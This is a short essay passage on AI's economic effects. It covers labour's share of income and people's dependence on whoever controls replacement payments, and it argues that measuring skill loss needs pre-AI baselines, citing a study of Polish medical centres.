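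A fall in labour's 60% share of income would not be a disaster if dividends or public payments replaced the lost earnings, but people would then depend on whoever controlled those payments. It would be worrying if labour's share fell while people's legal or political claims to that other income weakened.

All these measurements need a baseline. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a change only because the Polish centres had records of what their doctors found before AI was introduced. A workplace that adopts AI without first testing its staff will have no comparable record, and its newest employees may never have done the job without it.
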